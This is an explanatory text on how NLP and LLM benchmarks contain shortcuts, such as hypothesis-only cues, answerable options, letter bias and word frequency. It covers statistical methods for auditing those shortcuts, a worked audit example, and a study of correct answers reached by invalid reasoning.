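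Hypothesis length also correlated with the label. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The classifier succeeded by combining many weak cues. Each of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appeared in at most 3.2% of the contradictions, so deleting a short list of suspicious words would not have fixed the dataset.

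### Whether models ignore the premise

A high score without the premise shows that a system can do well without using it, but systems that are given the premise may still use it.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They tested three of the leading systems of the time on both sets, and the best one scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on cues in the hypotheses. But a system that always agreed with the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on the hard items, so the 72.7% score is also evidence that the best system used the premises.

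Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models ignore the premise. They chose SNLI items that a simple model could solve, usually from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl was walking the ox in a green field, so the label was contradiction. In the new premise, the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, so the label became entailment. The hypothesis stayed the same, so any cues in it still pointed to contradiction.

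Srikanth and Rudinger gave 300 of these items to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, after training it on the ordinary SNLI data. It answered about 73% of them correctly, compared with 91% of the original test items. A model that treated each item as an unordered set of words scored only 16%. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the premise, even though it could have answered many of its training items without it. It did worst on items that changed from neutral to entailment, scoring 42%, so the old cues may still have influenced it. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs".

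### An argument test where the warning was right

In another well-known case, a model had the whole input but apparently did not use all of it. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a reason, a claim and two possible *warrants*, which are unstated assumptions that link the reason to the claim. The system must pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

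Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on this task 20 times. Its best run scored 77.0%, only about three points below the average for people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao found this score suspicious because the items require world knowledge that BERT was not given, and almost all earlier systems had scored below 60%.

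The most obvious cue was the word *not*. They defined two quantities for any such word:

- *coverage*: the share of items in which the word appears in exactly one of the two warrants
- *productivity*: the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is the correct one

In the whole dataset, *not* had a coverage of .64 and a productivity of .61. A rule that picks the warrant with *not*, and guesses when neither or both contain it, would be right on .64 × .61 + .36 × .5 = 57% of the items. In the test set alone, coverage was .77 but productivity only .52, so the same rule would score about 51.5%. This means that *not* alone explains very little of BERT's test score. BERT must have combined it with other cues, and Niven and Kao found weaker ones in common words like *is*, *do* and *are*.

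"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" reported that BERT's best run scored 71.2% when trained on the warrants alone. Adding the reasons raised the best score to 75.0%, and adding the claims instead raised it to 73.2%. The paper argued that these gains of about four and two points account for the six-point gap between 71% and BERT's best score of 77% with the full input. This is weak evidence, because it compares the best of 20 runs in each condition, and the average score fell when either the reasons or the claims were added.

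Their other test is much more convincing. For every item, they added a copy with the opposite claim, which made the other warrant correct. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the same reason supports it only if all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once. A system that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times and scores exactly 50%, whatever cues it has learned.

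BERT averaged 50.4% on the mirrored test set, and its best score was 53.3%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. More precisely, it had learned nothing useful about them from this training set, which had only 1,210 items and was full of cues.

RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI without the premises, and BERT scored up to 71% on the argument task without the arguments. Despite these similar scores, RoBERTa used the premises when given the full input, while BERT made almost no use of the claims. Only changing the part of the input that the baseline ignores revealed this difference.

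### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

A partial-input baseline can also miss a shortcut completely. This matters for frequency, because many frequency shortcuts compare two words and removing one of them makes the comparison impossible. Take four invented entailment items, with verb frequencies per million words:

| Premise verb | Hypothesis verb | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Yes |
| 100 | 10 | No |
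| 10 | 100 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 100 | No |

Answering yes whenever the hypothesis verb is more common than the premise verb gets all four items right. A system that sees only the hypotheses can only guess, because each verb frequency appears equally often with yes and no. Testing a system on only the premises would reveal the problem here, because the rarer premise verbs go with yes.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a shortcut can be invisible from both sides. They put a code word in every premise and another in every hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

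| Code in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so neither half of an item on its own gives any information about the label. A system that sees both halves can memorise the nine combinations and get every answer right without understanding any of the sentences.

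They also looked for a natural example in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. A second model that also saw the last noun of the premise scored 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the items the first model got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was *camera*. The first model answered entailment, and the second correctly answered contradiction. In the training data, similar sentences about crying children were contradictions when the premise mentioned a camera, because people in photos usually smile at cameras.

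Feng and colleagues count this as an artefact, since the word *camera* on its own neither contradicts nor supports the hypothesis. It could also be seen as common sense about photographs. Either way, an ordinary hypothesis-only baseline would not have detected it.

### Choosing an answer without the question

Researchers can run such tests on large language models with little or no training on the dataset, by leaving out part of the prompt. For multiple-choice items, they usually remove the question and keep the answer options.

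In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer options without the questions, and a few solved examples in the same format. They used three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text). In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag. In that benchmark, people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have shown the models which ending was correct.

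The models did not seem to have memorised the tests. When Balepur and colleagues showed them a question with the correct answer repeated as all four choices, the models could not reliably name the letter that answer had in the original test.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude. They used 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, the last of which covers graduate-level subjects. All the models scored well above chance without seeing the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

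Step-by-step reasoning before the answer improved scores in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models were given the questions, but in only 15 when they were given just the options. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's options-only score slightly.

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored much higher with the questions than without them. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored only a little higher with the questions when they answered without reasoning, so their ordinary scores on that benchmark may depend a good deal on the answer options. The gap widened noticeably when the models reasoned first.

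### Working out what the question was

Scores on partial input do not necessarily come from superficial tricks. If the options are coal, oil, natural gas and wind, a reader can guess that the question asks for a renewable source of energy. That guess requires some of the knowledge the question was supposed to test.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger looked for such strategies in the models' written reasoning. They sorted 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC items, taken from three models, and half of these pieces had led to correct answers. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns and tried to infer the question. Sometimes they used a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow cues were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers.

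When a model tried to infer the question and then chose the correct option, the question it inferred had the same meaning as the real one 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%.

Part of this contrast is unavoidable. If a model chooses a wrong option and guesses a question which that option answers, the guess can hardly match the original question. The 83% is better evidence of reconstruction, although a model could choose an option for a shallow reason and then write a question to fit it. A model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how it reached its answer. In checks, the reasoning usually matched the chosen answer and mentioned cues that the researchers had planted, but they treat it only as "soft evidence".

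*From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 current models on four medical benchmarks and found that the strongest could reconstruct about 25% of the questions from the options alone. Models that were better at this also scored higher on the ordinary tests. This does not show that reconstruction raised their scores, since stronger models could be better at both tasks.

Whether reconstruction is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. On a science test, a model that infers the question and answers it has shown some knowledge of science, but on a reading comprehension test it has avoided the task. Even a science test has a weakness if its options reveal the question, because they then help the model answer. *From Small to Large* also tested models on the questions without the options. The average lead of the large models over smaller ones from the same companies grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points,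 so the options had made the smaller models look more capable than they were.

An item with a shallow cue is easier to identify as flawed, and sometimes easy to fix. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the correct answer, because it was the only option that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

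### BenchMarker's vote of three models

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic check. It shows GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options and takes a majority vote on the answer. The models also guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess matches the original. BenchMarker reports a shortcut if the vote is correct but the guessed question does not match.

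The researchers applied the program to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the three models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone. But their guesses about the missing questions usually matched the real ones, so the program reported shortcuts in only 6% of the items. The table gives the percentage of items with reported shortcuts for four of the benchmarks, along with the average accuracy of ten models that saw the full questions.

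| Benchmark | Items with a reported shortcut | Accuracy on those items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 31% | 74% | 79% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 23% | 80% | 80% |
| MMLU | 12% | 76% | 80% |
| TruthfulQA | 6% | 60% | 78% |

The affected items were slightly harder on average across the 12 benchmarks, though they should have been easier if models used these shortcuts when they saw the full questions. Removing these items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

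One reason may be that some of the reported shortcuts are lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two of them would be right on about 16% of the items:

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = .156

With three options, as in SocialIQA, the figure is 26%. A model that guesses the answer by luck rarely reconstructs the question correctly, so BenchMarker would count most of these items as having shortcuts. The models do not guess on every item, but luck could still explain much of the 12% for MMLU and the 23% for SocialIQA. Luck is less likely to explain the 31% for HellaSwag.

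The judge also makes mistakes. GPT-5, the most reliable of the models the researchers considered for this role, agreed with people on 82% of 271 test items, so small figures like the 6% for TruthfulQA are uncertain.

BenchMarker also checks whether items appear online and whether they are badly written. It found 47% of the TruthfulQA items on the internet, where models could have encountered them in training. It also reported that every HellaSwag item broke at least two of 19 rules for writing good multiple-choice questions. Removing items with two or more of these writing errors changed models' rankings by up to two places.

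### Whether the most common option is the right one

The corpus frequency of each option is one possible cue to the answer. If a test-taker must choose between Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo without seeing the question, Paris might be a good guess because people write about it more.

Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested this idea on university exams in biological psychology and immunopharmacology and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Many options are phrases or sentences that seldom occur word for word in a corpus, so the researchers converted all the options of an item into a single vector and retrieved the five most similar passages from Wikipedia. They then assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. An option assigned three of the five passages has a prevalence of .6.

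The table shows how often the most common option was correct, which is the score of a rule that always picks it.

| Question set | Items | Chance | Most prevalent option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological psychology, three options | 319 | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| Biological psychology, four options | 278 | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Immunopharmacology | 489 | 25.0% | 27.4% |
| SciQ | 939 | 25.0% | 34.0% |

The rule beat chance on every set, but only the nine-point gain on SciQ is far outside the margin of error. The 5.9-point gain on the four-option psychology questions only just exceeds its margin of about five points. The other two gains are well within their margins.

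Correct answers also tended to be more prevalent than incorrect ones in textbooks on the same subjects, but not consistently in BEIR, a larger and more general collection that includes news articles and forum threads.

Whether the rule works depends largely on who or what wrote the wrong options. Zotos and colleagues had several language models write new wrong options for SciQ. The rule scored 39.0% with options from the largest Qwen3 model they used, but only 19.4% with options from GPT-OSS-120B, where a test-taker would do better to avoid the most prevalent option.

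Students do not seem to benefit from the cue. In both university subjects, the prevalence of the correct answer was unrelated to how many students got the question right. In a separate experiment, 106 people saw only the options and picked the term they thought most people would recognise. They slightly favoured the less prevalent terms. Zotos and colleagues suggest that writers rarely need to explain or mention what everyone already knows.

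Frequency within the dataset can be a cue too. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a baseline that ignores the question and picks the option that was most often correct in the training data. It scored 28.1% on 3,842 test questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The rule is similar to learning which words are typical hypernyms in BLESS but much less useful here, probably because few answers occur in many questions.

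### A preference for the letter A

Models can be biased toward some answer letters even when the options contain no cues. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied this using MMLU in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*. Such tests are often scored by giving the model the question and the four options, then taking the letter with the highest next-token probability as its answer. The letters have different probabilities to begin with, much as common words have higher probabilities than rare ones.

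To measure these base rates, the researchers removed the question and replaced all four options with the word "choice". They averaged the results over all 24 orders of the letters, so that position could not explain a preference for one letter. Every model they tested favoured A.

This preference does little to inflate MMLU scores, because the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters. The average share per subject ranges from 23.1% for A to 27.0% for D, so a model that always answered A would score about as well as one that guessed at random. Of the three correlations, *b* is high but *a* is close to zero. The preference can still distort comparisons between questions, since a model may seem to know an answer only because the answer is A.

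Moore and colleagues created Nvr-X-MMLU, a test made up of four versions of MMLU. In the "never A" version, they moved the options so that A is never correct, and they did the same for B, C and D in the other versions. A model's final score is the lowest of its four results. Always answering A gives 0% on the "never A" version and 33% on the others, so the final score is 0%. Random guessing still gives 25%.

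| Model | MMLU | Never A | Never B | Never C | Never D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-2 chose A almost every time. Mistral also had a strong preference, and its final score is 12 points below its MMLU score. Llama 3 lost less than two points.

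The final scores are good for detecting a letter preference, but they don't measure knowledge fairly. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40% of the questions. One guesses A on the rest, and the other guesses evenly among the letters. Both would score 55% on a version of MMLU with perfectly balanced answer letters. On Nvr-X-MMLU, when A is never correct, the first would score 40% because all its guesses are wrong, while the second would still score 55%. As with the frequency-matched words in SemEval-2020, changing the answers lowers the score of a model whose bias was otherwise harmless.

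Moore and colleagues also tried to remove the preference by putting each letter into the prompt in turn, as in "answer choice A is the", and comparing the probabilities of the same next word, *best*. Since the predicted word was always the same, differences between the letters' own probabilities should not have mattered. But the preferences did not disappear, and accuracy fell sharply for every model except GPT-2, which was already near chance. Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU dropped from 57.4% to 34.1%.

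The models in these experiments were small and saw no solved examples, so larger ones may behave differently. A preference for one answer distorts results more when the answers are not balanced. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) gives the example of a yes-or-no questionnaire about violence. If *yes* is the violent answer to most questions, a model that prefers the word *yes* will seem violent, but the same model will seem peaceful if the questions are rewritten so that *no* is the violent answer.

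## How to test an existing benchmark for shortcuts

Auditing a benchmark requires testing both whether a surface feature, such as word frequency or the presence of *not*, predicts the gold labels (correlation *a*) and whether a particular system uses that feature (correlation *b*). Either correlation can be high while the other is near zero.

| | The system uses the feature | The system does not use it |
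|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts the labels | The score is probably inflated, as with BERT on the argument task. | The score may be sound, but a system with less ability could match it. RoBERTa on SNLI comes close to this case. |
| The feature does not predict the labels | The feature cannot raise the score and may lower it, as frequency did in SemEval-2020 Task 1. | The feature is harmless here, though others may not be. |

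RoBERTa's result does not hold for every dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment to more tasks and found that models given the full input sometimes rely on such cues, depending on the task and data.

### Testing single words against the labels

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed testing language understanding with data in which no single feature gives any information about the label on its own. They call a task with such data a *competency problem*, and argue for this standard because meaning depends on how words combine. For example, *amazing* is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a hostile one.

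Their test compares how often a word occurs with a label and how often it would do so by chance:

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of items that contain the word, *p* is the share of those items that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word gives no information about the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative items, and a word appears in 400 items, 240 of them positive. Then *p* is .6, *p*₀ is .5, the denominator is √(.25/400) = .025, and *z* is (.6 − .5)/.025 = 4. A word unrelated to the label would have a *z* of 4 or more about three times in 100,000.

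SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so about one would reach a *z* of 4 by luck even if none were related to the labels. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Dividing .01 by 28,000 raises the required *z* to about 4.96, so the word in the example would fail. It would pass if the auditor had tested only 1,000 words at the .05 level, which requires a *z* of about 3.9.

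With two equally common labels, the share needed to reach 4.96 falls from 75% for a word in 100 items to 62% for a word in 400 and 52.5% for a word in 10,000. A significant word may therefore be of little use to a system. If the 400 items in the example come from a dataset of 10,000, guessing from that word alone raises accuracy from 50% to only 50.4%.

Collecting more data does not remove such a bias. Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who starts with balanced items but discards a proportion *r* of the negative ones that contain a certain word. The share of positive items among the remaining items with that word is then 1/(2 − *r*). If the writer discards a third, the share is .6, as in the example. Collecting four times as many items from the same writer would leave the share at .6 and raise *z* from 4 to 8.

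"Competency Problems" found many more suspicious words in SNLI than earlier studies, which had looked mainly for words with a very strong preference for one label. *For* and *to* had the highest *z* for neutral items, and *there* had the highest for entailment. To see whether a model had learned these weaker associations, the paper trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words as inputs. The model gave each label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are very unnatural, however, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

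### When a single word is legitimate evidence

Gardner and colleagues regard every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious in a competency problem. Eisenstein (2022) objected in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this treats very different words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both *pizza* and *amazing* go with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, but changing *amazing* to *greasy* probably doesn't. Other reviewers may dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use *amazing* negatively.

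Eisenstein also showed how hard it is to meet the standard. In a toy language where every review has a subject, a verb that may be negated and an adjective, the verb and adjective are each uninformative about the label only if negation is perfectly balanced. Positive reviews would have to contain "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great", and negative ones "wasn't great" as often as "was disappointing". Even then, adding *not* to a review would reverse its meaning, so a word can matter a great deal without correlating with the label.

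*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction and argues that features the label really depends on are more common in language tasks. Gardner and colleagues themselves make an exception in a test of which word a phrase belongs to. They do not count it as an artefact that, after *have*, a phrase with *of* almost always belongs to the noun, as in "have a cup of tea".

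The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a program for sorting reviews should use the word *amazing*, but they want a test of understanding to control for it. In an audit, the *z*-test is best used to find candidate shortcuts. The auditor then has to judge whether changing each word would change the correct answer, because no statistic can determine that.

### Classifiers that combine simple features

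Testing words one at a time misses cues that predict the answer only in combination. An auditor can look for these by training a simple classifier on surface features and checking its accuracy on items left out of its training.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tested 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for shortcuts, including tests of legal, causal and moral reasoning. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. Most of their classifiers used only individual words and pairs of neighbouring words from each prompt, while others used measures of readability and vocabulary.

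They scored the classifiers with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa exceeded .2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded .6 on SpaceNLI, which tests inferences about space, and on Corporate Lobbying, a legal test. When there are two answers and guessing scores 50%, a kappa of .2 corresponds to 60% accuracy and .6 to 80%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then tested whether language models used these patterns. They collected results from 44 models and compared the models' accuracy on predictable items, which the classifiers had got right, with their accuracy on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Writer tended to do better on the predictable items. After correction for the number of model families tested, the *p*-values were between .059 and .089, so none met the usual .05 threshold. The predictable items may also have been easier for other reasons, and the researchers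 call the evidence inconclusive.

A classifier that uses only a few surface features of the answers can be enough to reveal a shortcut. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used six features, which measure negation, hedging, length and variety of vocabulary, on the two-answer version of TruthfulQA. Without access to the questions, its classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations, though some of this negation is legitimate, because true answers to questions about misconceptions often deny something. On HaluEval QA, a test of spotting made-up answers, the same features gave an AUC of .973, largely because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

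BenchMarker reported few shortcuts in TruthfulQA, but it ignores items whose questions the models can reconstruct. An answer that begins with a denial may help the models reconstruct the question.

A more powerful classifier finds more patterns, but it may also answer using what it learned in earlier training. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separated these two effects for questions about images and videos. They gave a language model only the text and scored it without training on the benchmark. Then they trained it on four-fifths of the test items and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had scored every item. The gain from training measures how much a system can learn from patterns in the test.

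The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in which over half the counting questions have the answer 2. On MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, the score fell by 0.7 points, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Success without images therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge on MMMU. The procedure took 36 minutes on one processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, and a simpler classifier with hand-made features trained in seconds on an ordinary computer.

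Classifiers can also miss a cue because there is too much other text. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model that reads the output of five analysis programs and predicts whether an immune-cell receptor will bind to a protein fragment. The model had an AUC of .81. A word-and-character classifier trained on all five outputs together performed at chance, which would normally suggest there was no shortcut. But when Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on each output separately, one reached .64. It had picked up parts of the catalogue numbers of protein structures, which appeared in a file name.

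### Checking whether a system uses the cue

The available checks differ greatly in cost and in what they can establish. The table starts with the cheapest.

| Check | What it needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Decision overlap: how often the system agrees with a shortcut rule | The system's existing answers | The answers follow the feature, perhaps for good reasons |
| Consistent and adversarial subsets: accuracy where the rule is right and where it is wrong | The same answers and the gold labels | The system does better where the shortcut works, though those items may be easier |
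| Partial input: running the system on part of each item | Another run | The system can manage without the rest, not that it normally does |
| Control condition: data without the phenomenon | New data, often made automatically | The system responds to something other than the phenomenon |
| Invariance test: changing the feature but not the correct answer | Edited items | The change affects the system's answers |
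| Sensitivity test: changing the correct answer but not the feature | Edited items, usually written by hand | If the system keeps its old answer, it is neglecting what matters |
| Retraining: changing the feature in the training data | Control over training | The training data cause the behaviour |

The terms *invariance test* and *sensitivity test* follow *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). Editing items by hand is slow. For Srikanth and Rudinger's sensitivity test, one author edited 600 items this way, and the other checked them without seeing the intended labels.

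Some invariance tests take much less work. When Liu and colleagues suspected that their model was relying on catalogue numbers, they replaced every number with a placeholder and ran the same model again. Its AUC fell from .81 to .50, which is chance. Deleting information can harm a model just because the input looks unfamiliar, so they also tried replacing the sequences of the protein fragments. The AUC was then .82, which suggests that the model's apparent skill in biology depended on the catalogue numbers.

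Namjoo and colleagues reversed the cues instead of deleting them. They had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of true ones. They tested nine classifiers trained on language models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers. Five scored below chance (50%), and the lowest scored 26.7%. On 131 naturally written pairs, all nine scored above 50%. Scores well below chance are hard to explain unless the classifiers relied on the cues. But these classifiers had trained on the benchmark's answers, so the result does not show that a chatbot answering the questions would rely on them too.

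### A worked audit

Suppose a test has 200 pairs of statements, and the task is to decide whether one entails the other. The correct answer is yes for half the pairs. A language model scores 80%, and an auditor suspects that verb frequency helps it choose the right answers.

The auditor starts with the labels. The rule "answer yes if the hypothesis has the more common verb" is right on 130 items, or 65%, which gives a *z* of .15/.035 = 4.2. Because the auditor has tried 20 features in all, a Bonferroni correction at the .05 level requires a *z* of 2.8. The result exceeds that threshold, so the auditor concludes that verb frequency predicts the labels.

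The auditor next trains a classifier that combines verb frequency with length, negation and the number of shared words. The auditor keeps together any pairs that differ only in direction, so that the classifier is never trained on one and tested on the other. The classifier scores 67%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points, which gives no sign that length, negation and shared words add much to verb frequency.

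The remaining steps concern the model. On the 130 consistent items it is right 117 times (90%), and on the 70 adversarial items it is right 43 times (61%). It agrees with the frequency rule on the 117 consistent items it gets right and the 27 adversarial items it gets wrong, which is 72% of the test. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the rule's, it would agree on 59%:

.80 × .65 + .20 × .35 = .59

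Verdict: the model's answers follow frequency more closely than its accuracy can explain, but the adversarial items may just be harder.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much the confound raises the score. If the test had equal numbers of consistent and adversarial items, and the model did as well on each kind as before, it would score (90 + 61)/2, or about 76%. So the confound adds only about four points, even though the gap between the subsets is 29 points.

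The auditor then hides the premises, and the model scores 54%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This result is inconclusive. The frequency rule compares two verbs, and hiding the premises leaves only one, so this test could easily miss the rule.

An invariance test is more informative. The auditor takes 100 consistent items and makes two versions of each by replacing one verb with a synonym. For "Ann whispered to Ben, so Ann talked to Ben", one version replaces *talked* with *spoke*, which is still more common than *whispered*. The other uses *conversed*, which is rarer than *whispered*. The correct answer is yes for both versions, but the frequency rule gets the second one wrong.

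The model is right on 88 items in the version that keeps the frequency order and on 70 in the version that reverses it. On 22 items it is right only in the first version, and on four it is right only in the second. If the change made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tests, so the auditor can conclude that the change in frequency affects the model's answers. Some of the effect may come from the difficulty of rare verbs, which the auditor could check by adding rare synonyms that leave the order unchanged. The model still gets 70% right when the rule gives the wrong answer, so it must be using more than frequency.

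Finally, the auditor reads the model's written reasoning for 50 of its 160 correct answers. In six of them (12%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 24%), the model reaches its answer by noting that one activity is more common than the other, without comparing what the verbs mean. So some correct answers came from the shortcut. The true share could be higher, because a model may use a cue without mentioning it.

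The 80% score is still the correct percentage of right answers, but the auditor should publish it alongside the frequency rule's 65% and the 61% on adversarial items.

### Right answers reached by invalid routes

Some shortcuts don't involve surface features and can be found only by checking the model's working. In a test of mathematical derivation, a model that guesses the right number gets the same mark as one that derives it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models reach the right answer without deriving it on difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

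Ren and colleagues count a correct solution as invalid if, at an essential step, the model replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test with a shortcut that does not establish the answer. One problem was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, then tested nearby odd numbers until it found six that worked. Ren and colleagues judged this invalid because the search replaced the number theory they thought the problem required. That judgment is debatable, since multiplying the six primes proves that the answer is correct.

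Their chemistry example is clearer. A model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it fits, without calculating the figures for the alternatives. Trying out candidates can be valid, however. In another solution, a model first used the data to derive an equation that the metal had to satisfy, then tested iron and ruled out the other candidates.

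A program that checks individual steps for mistakes is a poor substitute for this kind of judgment, because a numerical search can be free of mistakes. When Ren and colleagues tried such a program, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were invalid by their definition.

#### How they judged the solutions

Ren and colleagues first had 21 experts with doctorates label 300 solutions as valid or invalid, with one expert per solution. They used 180 of these to refine instructions for three language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) and kept 120 for a final check. The models were given the problem and the solution but not the official answer, and they decided by majority vote whether the solution was valid. No model judged its own solutions. When one of the three had written a solution, it counted as invalid only if the other two both judged it invalid.

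They applied this procedure to 3,528 solutions by eleven models. Among the answers credited as correct, the share judged invalid ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. The requirement that both other judges agree lowers Gemini's share. The next lowest was 11.0% for Kimi-K3, whose answers were judged by the ordinary majority vote.

#### How reliable the judging was

The judges agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, only about 10 percentage points more than if they had called every solution valid. In chemistry, they agreed on 64.9%, slightly less than the 67% they would have reached that way.

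| | Judges said invalid | Judges said valid |
|---|---|---|
| Expert said invalid | 63 | 40 |
| Expert said valid | 32 | 158 |

The judges found 61.2% of the invalid solutions and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the valid ones. About a third of the solutions they flagged were valid according to the experts. The experts may also have been wrong. Each solution had only one expert label, so we can't tell how often two experts would have agreed.

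Ren and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because the judges missed more invalid solutions (40) than they wrongly flagged valid ones (32). But this depends on how common invalid solutions are. They made up 35% of the experts' sample. If only 10% of a model's solutions were invalid, judges with the same error rates would flag 21%:

.612 × .10 + .168 × .90 = .21

By this calculation, the judges would overstate any true rate below about 30%, and most of the models' published figures are lower than that.

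The judges probably flag fewer valid solutions by mistake in ordinary use. Ren and colleagues deliberately filled the experts' sample with solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, so its valid solutions probably included many doubtful ones. On 603 solutions to easy problems, the judges flagged only 2.2%. When Ren and colleagues corrected the earlier judge's results for how they had chosen the sample, the estimated rates rose in all three subjects. There is good evidence that invalid routes are common on hard problems, but the exact percentages for individual models are uncertain.

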